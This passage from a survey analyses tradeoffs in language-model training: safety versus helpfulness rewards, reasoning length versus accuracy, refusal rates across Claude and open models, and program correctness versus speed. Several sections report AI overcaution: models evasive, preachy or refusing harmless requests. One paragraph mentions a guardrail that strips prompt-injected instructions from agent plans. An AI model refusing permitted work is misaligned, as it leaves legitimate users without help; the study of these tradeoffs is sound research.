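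The scoring had also changed, because the researchers now told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive answer when two were equally harmless. The older model trained for both goals had learned from comparisons made without that instruction, and those comparisons had probably rewarded evasion. The researchers suspect that the new instruction lowered the older model's harmlessness score. Its score also fell late in training, probably because it was becoming more evasive. Part of the measured improvement therefore comes from judging the older model by a standard it wasn't trained to meet.

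Another difference is that the constitutional models began reinforcement learning after the supervised stage, while the models trained on human feedback began from a pre-trained model. The whole procedure produced better models by the new standard, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of the principles.

The new procedure also had tradeoffs. Each further rewrite raised the harmlessness score and lowered the helpfulness score. When the model that compared answers wrote out its reasoning first, the trained assistant became slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful. Models trained for too long became preachy and began answering offensive questions by telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

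### Rewarding the most helpful safe answer

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) took the idea further at OpenAI. The company had previously trained models to comply or refuse based on the request, which made them sensitive to wording. For example, o3 gave full technical details when a user asked for the electrical specifications for igniting a pyrotechnic material, but refused when the user worded the same request more suspiciously.

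Safe-completion training judges the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. In the supervised stage, the model learns to choose between a full answer, a limited answer that stays general, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, one reward model scores helpfulness h and another scores safety s, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

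$$r = h \times s$$

An answer that is useless or clearly unsafe gets zero reward, however well it does on the other measure. In the three-response example, refusing and complying would both get zero and the partial answer would get 0.63. A refusal that offers good alternatives can still get a high reward, because helpfulness can also be indirect.

Multiplying the two scores still allows some tradeoff between helpfulness and safety. An answer with a minor violation might score 1 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety, for a reward of 0.8. A fully safe answer that scores 0.7 for helpfulness would earn 0.7, so training would favour the first answer.

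The researchers trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which used the new method but differed in many other ways. People then compared answers to 2,000 requests related to illegal behaviour.

| | Refusal training | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: rated safe | 87% | 90% |
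| Controlled pair: judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

The controlled pair is the best evidence here that a new kind of answer can move the Pareto front outward. The model trained to give the new kind of answer beats the refusal-trained model on both average scores, and the two had the same architecture, pre-training data and amount of safety training. But the pair includes only one refusal-trained model, so the comparison can't show how the two methods' whole curves differ.

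Automatic grading of responses to about 9,000 requests from ChatGPT users gave similar results. In the controlled pair, safety improved on requests with both harmless and harmful uses and stayed about the same on the rest. Helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, by more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4. On this scale, a bare refusal scores 1, a refusal with safety education scores 2, and a refusal with useful alternatives scores 3. The gain therefore mostly reflects better refusals rather than more help with harmful plans.

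This grading has two weaknesses. First, it averages helpfulness only over safe answers, so when a refusal-trained model fully answers a risky request and the grader marks the answer unsafe, its helpfulness isn't counted. Second, OpenAI had rewritten its policy on illegal behaviour. Models had previously refused requests that seemed to seek advice on wrongdoing. Under the new policy, an answer is unsafe if it would materially help someone cause harm, so a general overview of how car thieves work is now acceptable, and a model trained to refuse such requests will look less helpful.

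The human ratings avoid both problems, because the raters didn't see the policy and chose the more helpful answer whether or not it was safe. The ratings support the main result, though the safety difference between the controlled models was small.

The controlled safe-completion model was slightly less safe than its counterpart on malicious requests about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably minor, the kind that a reward tolerating small violations might produce. Unsafe answers from safe-completion models were generally less dangerous. On 620 requests related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

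Limited answers are also less useful to legitimate users. When asked the technical question about pyrotechnics, GPT-5 withheld the figures and suggested the manufacturer's data sheet and a licensed specialist. This helps a professional preparing a fireworks display less than o3's full answer does.

### When a better answer is possible but training misses it

Teaching a model a new kind of answer may not take much data. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) used 524 examples about self-harm to teach supportive responses instead of refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider move in research towards explanations and safer alternatives. Whether a model then uses the new answer depends on the rewards.

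A model can also ask what the user means, which may reveal whether a request is harmless. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) trained models that handle images and text to ask such questions. Reward rules borrowed from earlier work on clarifying questions included a bonus for finishing quickly, which discouraged the model from asking questions in risky cases. When safety and the penalty for unnecessary refusals had similar weights, the model swung between refusing too much and complying unsafely. The final reward rules gave safety much more weight and included only a small speed bonus.

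Tool-using agents can revise a plan instead of proceeding or refusing. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) trained a guardrail, a model that checks an agent's plans, to remove malicious instructions hidden in the agent's inputs and keep the user's original task. The untrained guardrail tended to reject the whole plan. Training let the agent complete many more legitimate tasks, but slightly more attacks succeeded on average, so at least part of the change was a move along the existing tradeoff between completing tasks and blocking attacks.

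Kim and Kumar (2026) report in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* that written reasoning before an answer, which could help a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, only partly reduces unnecessary refusals. They gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open reasoning models and found that the models rarely explored a harmful line of thought. When a model did, its final answer tended to be harmful too.

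Their method rewards the model for considering harmful possibilities in its reasoning and separately for giving a safe final answer. It also rewards helpfulness on harmless prompts. When they applied the sum of the two safety rewards to the whole response, the reasoning grew steadily more harmful and answers to harmless prompts got worse. Applying each reward only to its own part of the response fixed this.

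The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model, SEAR, had the best balance between safety and avoiding unnecessary refusals among the tested open models of its size. It beat TARS, an earlier method that trains models to reason about safety. SEAR started from TARS's supervised model, so the comparison nearly isolates the effect of changing the rewards.

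## A worked case: answer length and accuracy

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, or intermediate working, before they give a final answer. Users pay for every token and wait while the model writes it, so developers want short chains as well as correct answers. A program can measure both chain length and accuracy, so the plot avoids judges' length bias and doesn't need the learned rewards used in the earlier experiment on helpfulness and verbosity.

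### Why reinforcement learning lengthens reasoning

Some of the lengthening is useful. A model that works step by step can solve problems it would get wrong if it answered immediately, so a reward for correct answers favours longer reasoning.

The training formula can also lengthen answers unnecessarily. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the update by its number of tokens, so longer wrong answers are penalised less per token. If two wrong answers both score −1, but one has 1,000 tokens and the other has 10,000, training pushes each token of the short answer down by 0.001 and each token of the long one by only 0.0001. Training therefore favours long answers among the wrong ones and short answers among the correct ones.

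A common fix, from a GRPO variant called DAPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group of answers instead. In *Sample More to Think Less*, Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues (2025) found that even with this fix, responses from Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, grew from 4,000 to 14,000 tokens in 100 training steps, although the reward penalised long correct answers. The researchers suspect that the fix also strengthens the reward for long correct answers. On programming problems, which this training didn't include, average length rose from 10,300 to 13,900 tokens while accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.7%.

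### A reward with an adjustable length penalty

To trace a curve, the developer needs a reward with a length penalty whose strength can vary. One example is the adaptive length penalty (ALP):

$$R(x,y) = \mathbf{1}[y \text{ is correct}] - \kappa \cdot \mathrm{len}(y) \cdot \max\!\left(a(x),\, \tfrac{1}{G}\right)$$

The first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. G is the number of answers the model generates for problem x in each training step, a(x) is the share of them that are correct, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. With κ = 0.0001 and G = 16, a 6,000-token answer loses 0.6 if all 16 answers are correct, but only 0.0375 if just one is. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) describes a general-purpose reasoning model whose training also relaxed the penalty on hard problems.

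Training a separate model at each value of κ is a form of reward-weight sweep, with accuracy as one reward and brevity as the other. At κ = 0, the reward depends only on accuracy.

### The curve in three small models

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, ran this sweep on Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B-Base and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had learned to reason from a larger model's output. They trained each model on mathematics problems, with 16 answers per problem and a limit of 16,000 tokens per answer. They also trained the DeepSeek model separately on programming problems. They used no KL penalty, so the models may have ended up at different distances from their starting points.

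For mathematics on the DeepSeek model, they compared unpenalised GRPO and DAPO with ALP and two other methods for shortening answers. RLOO-LP penalises a correct answer based on its length relative to other correct answers to the same problem, and DRPO gives short correct answers more weight in training. For the other models and for programming, they compared ALP with unpenalised DAPO.

On the DeepSeek model, accuracy on all four mathematics tests rose with average answer length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell under all three methods. It also peaked and then declined on both programming tests. The largest reported gap came from Qwen3-4B-Base on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. The best penalised model scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the unpenalised model scored 19.5% with over 12,000.

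That gap is unlikely to be sampling noise, because each model answered every problem 64 times. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the 24.7% is the best result from several penalty strengths, so some of the lead may come from luck in training or selection. The same pattern appears across methods and tests, which is better evidence than this one comparison.

Nohara and colleagues also ruled out two simple explanations for the DeepSeek model. The strongly penalised models had processed fewer tokens in training, but the short-answer models still did worse when the researchers compared all the models after equal computing time. Long answers might have run into the 32,000-token limit in testing, but doubling the limit did not remove the peak.

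Some curves have no clear peak. For Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy peaked mildly among the penalised models on three of the four tests, but the unpenalised model matched or slightly exceeded that peak. Stopping at the peak would have saved tokens without improving accuracy. On AIME 2025, the hardest test, accuracy kept rising with length for both Qwen models, from 27.4% to 35.6% for the 1.7B model and from 13.3% to 21.5% for the 4B model. A penalty chosen for the 4B model on AIME 2024 would therefore have lowered its accuracy on AIME 2025.

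### Better common answers, more scattered samples

To find out why accuracy falls after the peak, Nohara and colleagues grouped each model's samples by their final answer. (They grouped programs that gave the same outputs on a set of test inputs.) They then measured mode accuracy, the share of problems on which the most common answer was correct, and mode leakage, the average share of samples that gave any other answer.

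Mode accuracy kept rising with length, even where average accuracy had levelled off or fallen, but leakage rose too. Longer reasoning made the most common answer more likely to be right, but it also made any single sample less likely to give that answer.

Suppose a test has ten problems. With short reasoning, a model's most common answer is right on five of them, and 90% of its samples on each problem give that answer. With long reasoning, the most common answer is right on six, but only 70% of samples give it. If every other sample is wrong, average accuracy is 45% with short reasoning and 42% with long reasoning.

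Very short answers also scatter, but for a different reason. On the DeepSeek model and Qwen3-1.7B, leakage was high at the shortest lengths, lowest near the peak and high again at the longest lengths. At the shortest lengths, the models had not yet converged on an answer, and their most common answer was often wrong.

This breakdown locates the loss but doesn't explain why long chains scatter. *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* (Parascandolo, Sangineto and colleagues, 2026) reviews three explanations. A model may reach a dead end and repeat itself, each extra step may add a chance of error, and GRPO's division by length may have trained the model to make wrong answers long. The paper cites a comparison in which accuracy fell more sharply with length in two models trained with GRPO or a variant than in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not trained that way. The training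 formula therefore probably contributes.

Wrong answers could also be longer because hard problems need more working. To separate the two effects, Shrivastava and colleagues compared answers to the same problem. Phi-4-reasoning-plus got some AIME 2025 problems right on some attempts and wrong on others. On 72% of those problems, longer answers were more likely to be wrong.

### Only the part before the peak is a tradeoff

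Shortening answers lowers accuracy when their length is below the peak. Past the peak, it improves both scores, so the models there are dominated and don't belong on the front.

A developer who samples only one side of the relation between length and accuracy will misread it. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a length penalty on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model whose answers to school mathematics questions were already short, at 78 tokens. Training cut them to 29 tokens, and accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. From this experiment alone, shortening answers seems to reduce accuracy a lot, but the reward favoured that trade. It subtracted 0.005 per token, so using 49 fewer tokens raised the reward by about 0.25, more than the 0.18 lost through lower accuracy.

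A developer whose models all lie beyond the peak would make the opposite mistake and conclude that there is no tradeoff, because each increase in the penalty would improve both scores. A large enough penalty would still make accuracy drop. The sweep therefore has to extend far enough for accuracy to fall as answers get shorter, and the plot has to include the dominated models beyond the peak.

The base model's limits also can't explain the drop in accuracy beyond the peak. The unpenalised run trained for accuracy alone, so if a penalised model is more accurate, either the unpenalised run stopped short of its optimum or its extra accuracy on the training problems didn't carry over to the test.

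The peak's position varies with the task in larger models too. Many of these let users choose an effort level, which controls how much the model reasons. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that very high effort still improved AIME scores, while maximum effort lowered accuracy for DeepSeek V4 Pro on graduate-level science questions and for GPT-5.2 on programming.

### Voting moves the peak

A developer can sample several answers and take the most common one instead of relying on a single answer. In the ten-problem example, majority voting over many samples would score 50% with short reasoning and 60% with long reasoning, so the longer answers would now be better. Mode accuracy kept rising with length in Nohara and colleagues' experiments, so voting moves the accuracy peak towards longer answers and can move it beyond the lengths they tested.

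Voting also multiplies the number of tokens, so a fair comparison has to fix the total. With about 13,000 tokens per problem, the developer could generate one answer from the unpenalised Qwen3-4B-Base model or two from the best penalised one.

Length can also help decide which votes to count. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) generated several chains in parallel, stopped when the first three had finished, and took a vote among their answers. For DeepSeek's largest R1 model, this was about 4% more accurate than ordinary voting at an average of 100,000 tokens per problem. Using only the first chain to finish worked well with small token budgets but generally did worse than ordinary voting with large ones.

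Parascandolo and colleagues keep every vote but give long answers less weight. At the start, an answer one standard deviation shorter than average gets a weight of 0.73, and one a standard deviation longer gets 0.27. The method then adjusts the weights as it works through the test, treating the majority answer to each question as correct. It beat ordinary voting across 11 models and 8 datasets without changing the models.

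### Giving each question the length it needs

Suppose an easy question takes 1,000 tokens to solve and a hard one takes 9,000. A model that spends 5,000 on each solves only the easy one. If it spends 1,000 and 9,000 instead, it solves both at the same average length. Better allocation can therefore move the whole curve of accuracy against length.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, found that a question's difficulty alone is a poor guide to how long the answer should be. They sampled 64 answers per question from Qwen3 models and compared long and short answers to the same question. Length had little effect on accuracy for questions that the models almost always or almost never solved. On questions the models solved 25% to 75% of the time, accuracy was highest near the average length of the correct answers and lower for shorter or longer answers.

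A fixed preference for short answers also caused problems during training. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus L/L_max, where L is the answer's length and L_max is the limit, Qwen3-4B first gave shorter answers without losing accuracy. Later its answers grew longer again, mainly because its wrong answers got longer. A reward for long answers lengthened them, but later in training the extra text seemed to be mostly repetition.

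Their method, CARE, chooses the direction separately for each question:

1. Generate 16 answers and sort them by length.
2. Compare the accuracy of the shorter eight with that of the longer eight.
3. If the shorter half is more accurate, subtract L/L_max from each answer's reward. If the longer half is, add it. If they tie, reward correctness alone.

The length term is never larger than 1, so a correct answer never scores below a wrong one. But the direction is noisy. When the researchers recomputed it from eight of the 16 answers, it matched the original about 74% of the time on questions where the original wasn't a tie.

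The table gives average accuracy and tokens per answer on four mathematics tests.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40.1%, 11,586 | 52.7%, 11,078 | 52.9%, 11,200 |
| GRPO | 41.2%, 9,049 | 54.8%, 7,767 | 58.6%, 8,371 |
| ALP | 42.3%, 9,862 | 54.9%, 7,389 | 58.8%, 8,292 |
| CARE | 43.8%, 8,154 | 57.4%, 6,907 | 59.6%, 7,707 |

CARE dominates the other methods at every size. However, each model has only one ALP result, and another penalty strength might have come closer to CARE. Plain GRPO shortened answers here, probably because training cut them off at 6,144 tokens, which works like a length penalty when the model usually writes more than that.

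Users can also allocate length without training the model. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models at different effort levels. When they raised GPT-5.6-sol from high to extra-high effort on 89 computing tasks, it solved five tasks it had previously failed but failed eight it had previously solved. They ran each setting only once, so the difference could be chance. The increase in cost was clearer, because on tasks that a model solved at every level, the highest effort cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

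They recommend starting at the lowest effort and moving up only when a check shows that the answer is wrong. This did at least as well as always using the highest effort, as expected, because a reliable check lets the user keep a correct answer from any level. It also cost less for most of the proprietary models, which is the more useful finding. However, many real tasks have no such check, and the models couldn't reliably choose the right effort from the task description alone.

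### Merging long- and short-reasoning models

Weight averaging offers another way to shorten answers. In *QA-Merging*, Zhong, Qu and colleagues (2026) combined a model that reasons at length with a related one that answers briefly, so that the merged model would reason at length only on questions that need it. They sampled 12 answers from each model to 128 questions and labelled each question with the more accurate model, or with the briefer one if they tied. In the 30% of layers where the two models' internal activity differed most, they tuned the mixing coefficients to make the merged model's activity resemble that of the preferred model. They averaged the other layers and applied a correction that needs no training.

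The table gives average accuracy and tokens per answer on seven reasoning tests.

| | 1.5B pair | 4B pair |
|---|---|---|
| Long-reasoning model | 44.3%, 8,162 | 79.3%, 11,566 |
| Short-reasoning model | 23.9%, 700 | 66.4%, 3,884 |
| Plain average of the two | 42.5%, 2,559 | 73.5%, 6,222 |
| QA-Merging | 44.9%, 2,404 | 76.4%, 5,959 |

For the smaller pair, QA-Merging used 70.5% fewer tokens than the long-reasoning model and was slightly more accurate. For the larger pair, it used 48.5% fewer tokens but lost 2.9 points of accuracy. Averaging alone produced most of the shortening, and the tuning mainly recovered accuracy. The merge took 20.7 minutes for the smaller pair, compared with 8 to more than 24 hours for four methods that retrain the model.

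The 128 questions came from three of the seven tests, which could have made the result look better than it was. But on the other four, the smaller merged model averaged 31.5%, compared with 30.3% for the long-reasoning model. The losses were largest on the hardest problems. On AIME 2025, accuracy fell from 25.6% for the smaller long-reasoning model to 20.0% for the merged one, and from 80.3% to 67.8% for the larger pair.

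*System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2026) chooses a new mixing coefficient for every question. On five mathematics tests, the long-reasoning version of Qwen3-4B scored 88.2%. A fixed mixture weighted 70% towards that version scored 89.9% with 73% as many tokens, and choosing the mixture per question raised the score to 91.6% with 71% as many. The fixed mixture therefore gave about half of the accuracy gain. The long-reasoning baseline may also be low. It scored 71.7% on AIME 2025, while Zhong and colleagues got 80.3% from what appears to be the same model, with longer answers.

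### What stays costly

Hard problems still need long answers. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with several kinds of length penalty, including one that applies only to tokens written after the first correct answer. That penalty removes needless checking without penalizing the reasoning that leads to the answer. The table compares accuracy and length on MATH-500, where most problems are easier, and on AIME 2025.

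| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 93.6%, 4,837 | 68.5%, 17,402 |
| Penalty after the first correct answer | 94.0%, 3,098 | 63.9%, 13,017 |
| Length limit of 8,000 tokens, then 4,000 | 93.4%, 2,703 | 55.5%, 10,770 |
| Penalty relative to other answers in the group | 92.2%, 1,734 | 50.2%, 7,475 |

On MATH-500, the model could shorten its answers by more than a third without losing accuracy. On AIME 2025, every method lost accuracy, and the losses grew as the answers got shorter. More careful penalties reduce this loss only slightly. For example, a fixed limit of 8,000 tokens scored 61.9%, while the penalty applied after the first correct answer scored 63.9% with answers of about the same length.

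Some of this tradeoff comes from the problems themselves. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) proves that, for a mathematical model of language models with limited internal bandwidth, the number of reasoning tokens some problems need grows at least in proportion to the input. These problems include deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains more ones than zeros, and whether a path connects two points in a network. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) found a similar pattern in real reasoning models on an algebra problem, where a reasoning chain of bounded length helped less as the input grew. A length penalty cannot remove the need for more tokens, but a different architecture, or a tool that does the counting, might.

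## Testing whether more capable models face the same tradeoff

Most of the experiments so far kept the base model fixed and changed the training. Changing the base model tests whether a tradeoff comes from the model's limited ability. Refusal is a useful place to start because a model has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and the two can look very alike.

### Thresholds and discrimination

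Suppose a model gives every request a suspicion score and refuses any that score above a threshold. The scores of harmless requests form a bell curve, and those of harmful requests form another with the same width but a higher average. The separation, d, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model refuses.

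| Harmless requests refused | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 37% | 75% |
| 5% | 26% | 64% | 91% |
| 20% | 56% | 88% | 98% |

Changing the threshold moves a model up or down within its column, which always trades one type of error for the other. A model that is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones is in a column further right, where it catches more harmful requests at every refusal rate.

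Retraining can increase the separation if earlier training left some of the base model's ability unused. Once training has used all of it, retraining can only move the threshold. A more capable base model may still do better, because it can pick up on details of a request that the weaker model misses.

A more capable model still can't tell harmless users from harmful ones when both send the same text, but information from outside the text can help. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, so that it can refuse more readily when a user is flagged as potentially high risk. Limited answers, like those that safe-completion training rewards, can also make the tradeoff less severe in these cases.

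The bell curves also give a rough way to tell whether two models differ in threshold or in discrimination. If a model refuses a share f of harmless requests and catches a share c of harmful ones, then

$$d = \Phi^{-1}(c) - \Phi^{-1}(f)$$

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the average, below which a share p of a bell curve lies. Two models with the same d on the same test are on the same curve. Real scores may not follow bell curves, especially far from the average, so small differences in d mean little.

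### Claude models on an easy test and a harder one

Companies often publish both error rates in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reports them for four models on two tests. The standard test has about 6,000 handwritten prompts in its original form and covers seven languages. The harder one has 140,000 generated prompts, all in English. Its harmful requests are worded to disguise their intent, and its harmless ones include elaborate justifications or academic framing.

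Each pair in the table gives the share of harmful requests that got a harmful reply, then the share of harmless requests that the model refused. The separations are calculated from these rates using the formula above, with every safe reply to a harmful request counted as a catch.

| Model | Standard test | d | Harder test | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 2.05%, 0.09% | 5.2 | 1.60%, 8.50% | 3.5 |
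| Haiku 4.5 | 1.30%, 0.26% | 5.0 | 1.38%, 6.01% | 3.8 |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.31%, 0.83% | 5.1 | 0.72%, 0.83% | 4.8 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.36%, 0.68% | 5.2 | 0.82%, 0.04% | 5.8 |

On the standard test, the models appear to trade one error for the other. Opus 4.6 gives fewer harmful replies than Sonnet 4.5 but refuses more harmless requests, and the two models separate harmful from harmless requests about equally well. On the harder test, Opus 4.6 is better than Sonnet 4.5 on both measures. The standard test had become too easy to show this difference because every model was close to perfect on it.

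Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are a closer comparison because they belong to the same class of model. On the harder test, refusals of harmless requests fell from 0.83% with Opus 4.5 to 0.04% with Opus 4.6, while harmful replies rose from 0.72% to 0.82%. Neither model dominates the other, but the fall in refusals was much larger than the rise in harmful replies.

Anthropic traces much of Sonnet 4.5's trouble to its habit of treating a detailed justification as a possible attempt to appear legitimate. In one example, a medical student described an upcoming presentation at length and asked for common symptoms of chemical exposure. Sonnet 4.5 refused, while Opus 4.6 disregarded the story and answered. Opus 4.6 may have understood the request better, or its training may simply have corrected the habit. Anthropic did find that later training reduced another refusal problem in Opus 4.6, whose early version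 refused too many harmless prompts containing images.

In the same card, Anthropic also compared each model's default mode with extended thinking, in which the model reasons for longer before it answers. This is a cleaner test of ability because the parameters are the same in both modes, so differences in training can't explain the results.

| Harder test | Default | Extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
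| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.56%, 11.69% | 1.65%, 5.32% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.95%, 7.15% | 1.81%, 4.87% |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.87%, 0.95% | 0.58%, 0.71% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.89%, 0.06% | 0.75%, 0.02% |

With extended thinking, both Opus models improved on both measures. Sonnet 4.5 refused less than half as many harmless requests as it did without extended thinking, and its rate of harmful replies stayed the same within the margin of error. Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the four, made fewer errors of one kind but more of the other. Extra reasoning therefore moved the curve outward for three of the four models.

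### Later models and changing tests

More recent cards don't continue the pattern of improvement on both measures. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares it with Opus 4.8, and its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 compares that model with Fable 5. Both cards report results on the API, the interface developers use, without added instructions, and on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, where a system prompt adds standing instructions that include safety guidance.

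| Model | API | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 2.54%, 0.35% | 1.21%, 0.55% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66%, 0.09% | 1.46%, 0.47% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06%, 0.01% | 0.46%, 0.59% |
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33%, 0% | 0.47%, 0.34% |

On the API, each newer model refused fewer harmless requests than its predecessor but gave more harmful replies. Opus 5's separation is only slightly higher than Opus 4.8's (4.9 compared with 4.7), so most of the change looks like a higher threshold for refusing. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 refused fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 with almost no change in harmful replies. That could be a real improvement, but Anthropic may also have changed the system prompt between the two models.

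The system prompt alone cut Fable 5.1's harmful replies from 5.33% to 0.47% and raised its refusals of harmless requests from zero to 0.34%. For Opus 5, the separation is 4.9 without the prompt and 4.8 with it, as expected if the prompt shifts the threshold for refusing. Two configurations of one model can therefore differ more than two generations of models do.

Part of the increase in harmful replies also depends on how replies are scored. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to give an injection dose but explained in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades such replies conservatively and counted many as harmful because of their procedural detail, even when they discouraged drug use.

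The tests also change. *Section 8*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview (an earlier 2026 model), describes a revised test with a new category for illegal and controlled substances. Mythos Preview failed more than a quarter of the prompts in that category. On the revised test, Opus 4.6's rate of harmful replies was 0.73%, about twice the 0.36% in its own card. Opus 4.6's original figure and Opus 5's 3.66% come from different tests, so they can't be compared directly.

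Even the figures for one model can change between cards. Fable 5's rate of harmful replies on claude.ai fell from 1.49% in July to 0.46% in September, while its API rate stayed at 3.06%. Anthropic attributes such changes to routine updates to its evaluations, but a different system prompt may better explain why only the claude.ai rate changed.

Developers also choose stricter thresholds as models become more capable, because a harmful answer from a stronger model can do more damage. In cybersecurity, for example, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. The safeguards can also interfere with harmless work, so users can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. When Anthropic tested cybersecurity requests in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet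 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. A model can therefore be better than its predecessor at telling harmful requests from harmless ones and still refuse more of the harmless ones.

### Independent tests of open models

Outside researchers can run the same test on many models, which avoids the problem of revisions between cards. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 older open models on four benchmarks. The table gives some of its results on OR-Bench, which combines harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones with a smaller set of harmful prompts. The separations are again calculated from the published rates.

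| Model | Harmful replies | Refusals of harmless requests | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 4.30% | 0.85% | 4.1 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.33% | 2.91% | 4.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.16% | 0.80% | 5.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.00% | 10.38% | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.30% | 11.12% | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46% | 3.67% | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 29.71% | 0.26% | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 15.69% | 0.13% | 4.0 |

Qwen 2 gave far fewer harmful replies than Qwen 1.5 but refused more than three times as many harmless requests. Qwen 2.5 kept that gain in safety and refused harmless requests only as often as Qwen 1.5. All three models have about 7 billion parameters, so the improvement must have come not from a larger network but from better training, which can itself make a model more capable.

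Refusals of harmless requests fell by about two thirds from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, while harmful replies rose slightly, within the margin of error. On ToxiGen, however, which tests statements about demographic groups, Llama's refusals of harmless prompts rose from 6.62% to 8.61%, and Qwen's stayed at just over 3%.

The two DeepSeek models come from the same generation, so comparing them is a better test of the effect of size. The larger one made about half as many errors of each kind on OR-Bench and did at least as well on both measures on the other three benchmarks. It still gave harmful replies to almost one in six harmful prompts, a higher rate than the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. A larger model could easily do worse than a smaller one that was trained differently.

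Across all the models, Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between the two error rates (r = −0.03) and concluded that they are effectively independent. But a lack of correlation between models doesn't rule out a tradeoff within each model. If models differed only in threshold, those that refused more harmless requests would give fewer harmful replies, whereas if they differed only in discrimination, the weaker ones would do worse on both. A mixture of the two can produce a correlation near zero. Airavata, a small Indian model, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still gave harmful replies to 11.7% of harmful ones, a separation of only about 1.4.

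*SSP-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark that generates its own prompts, found a much clearer tradeoff. Models that scored higher on safety tended to refuse more harmless borderline questions, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Qwen 3.5 models, for example, scored 98% to 99% on safety but answered 78% to 84% of the harmless questions. This pattern would appear if the tested models were about equally good at telling harmful questions from harmless ones and differed mainly in their thresholds for refusing. The two studies used different prompts, so these results don't show that Qwen got worse after version 2.5.

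The choice of judge adds another uncertainty. Hasan and Biswas used two judge models, whose results agreed closely for refusals (r = 0.99) but much less for harmful replies (r = 0.36). On ToxiGen, Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful replies was 0.11% with one judge and 1.12% with the other, a tenfold difference that is larger than many of the differences between generations.

### Slow programs and wrong programs

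All of these comparisons use one or two points per model, so they can't show a whole curve. *Correctness vs Efficiency*, a May 2026 study by Kunhao Zheng and colleagues at Meta, traced curves for models of two sizes. It used competitive programming, where a program can fail by giving wrong answers or by using too much time or memory.

The researchers varied the strictness of the tests used in training. Write R_k for the reward at level k:

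$$R_k(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if program } y \text{ passes every test with input length below } 10^k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

At k = 2, a slow program can earn the full reward because the inputs are tiny. The strictest level used every test, including large inputs that only efficient programs can handle in time. The researchers trained a separate model at each of six levels, using the same starting model and problems, and evaluated every model on the full set of tests.

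These are the results on hard problems for two levels of strictness, averaged over three training runs of a 32-billion-parameter model called CWM.

| Tests used in training | Too slow or too much memory | Wrong answer or crash |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs below 1,000 characters | 17.3% | 37.5% |
| All tests | 8.7% | 49.0% |

Stricter training halved the first kind of failure but increased the second. Across the whole benchmark, the two sets of models solved 61.7% and 61.6% of problems. Some of this tradeoff is arithmetic, because if the solve rate stays constant, one kind of failure can fall only if another rises. More surprisingly, the solve rate didn't improve, even though the strictest training used the same standard as the evaluation.

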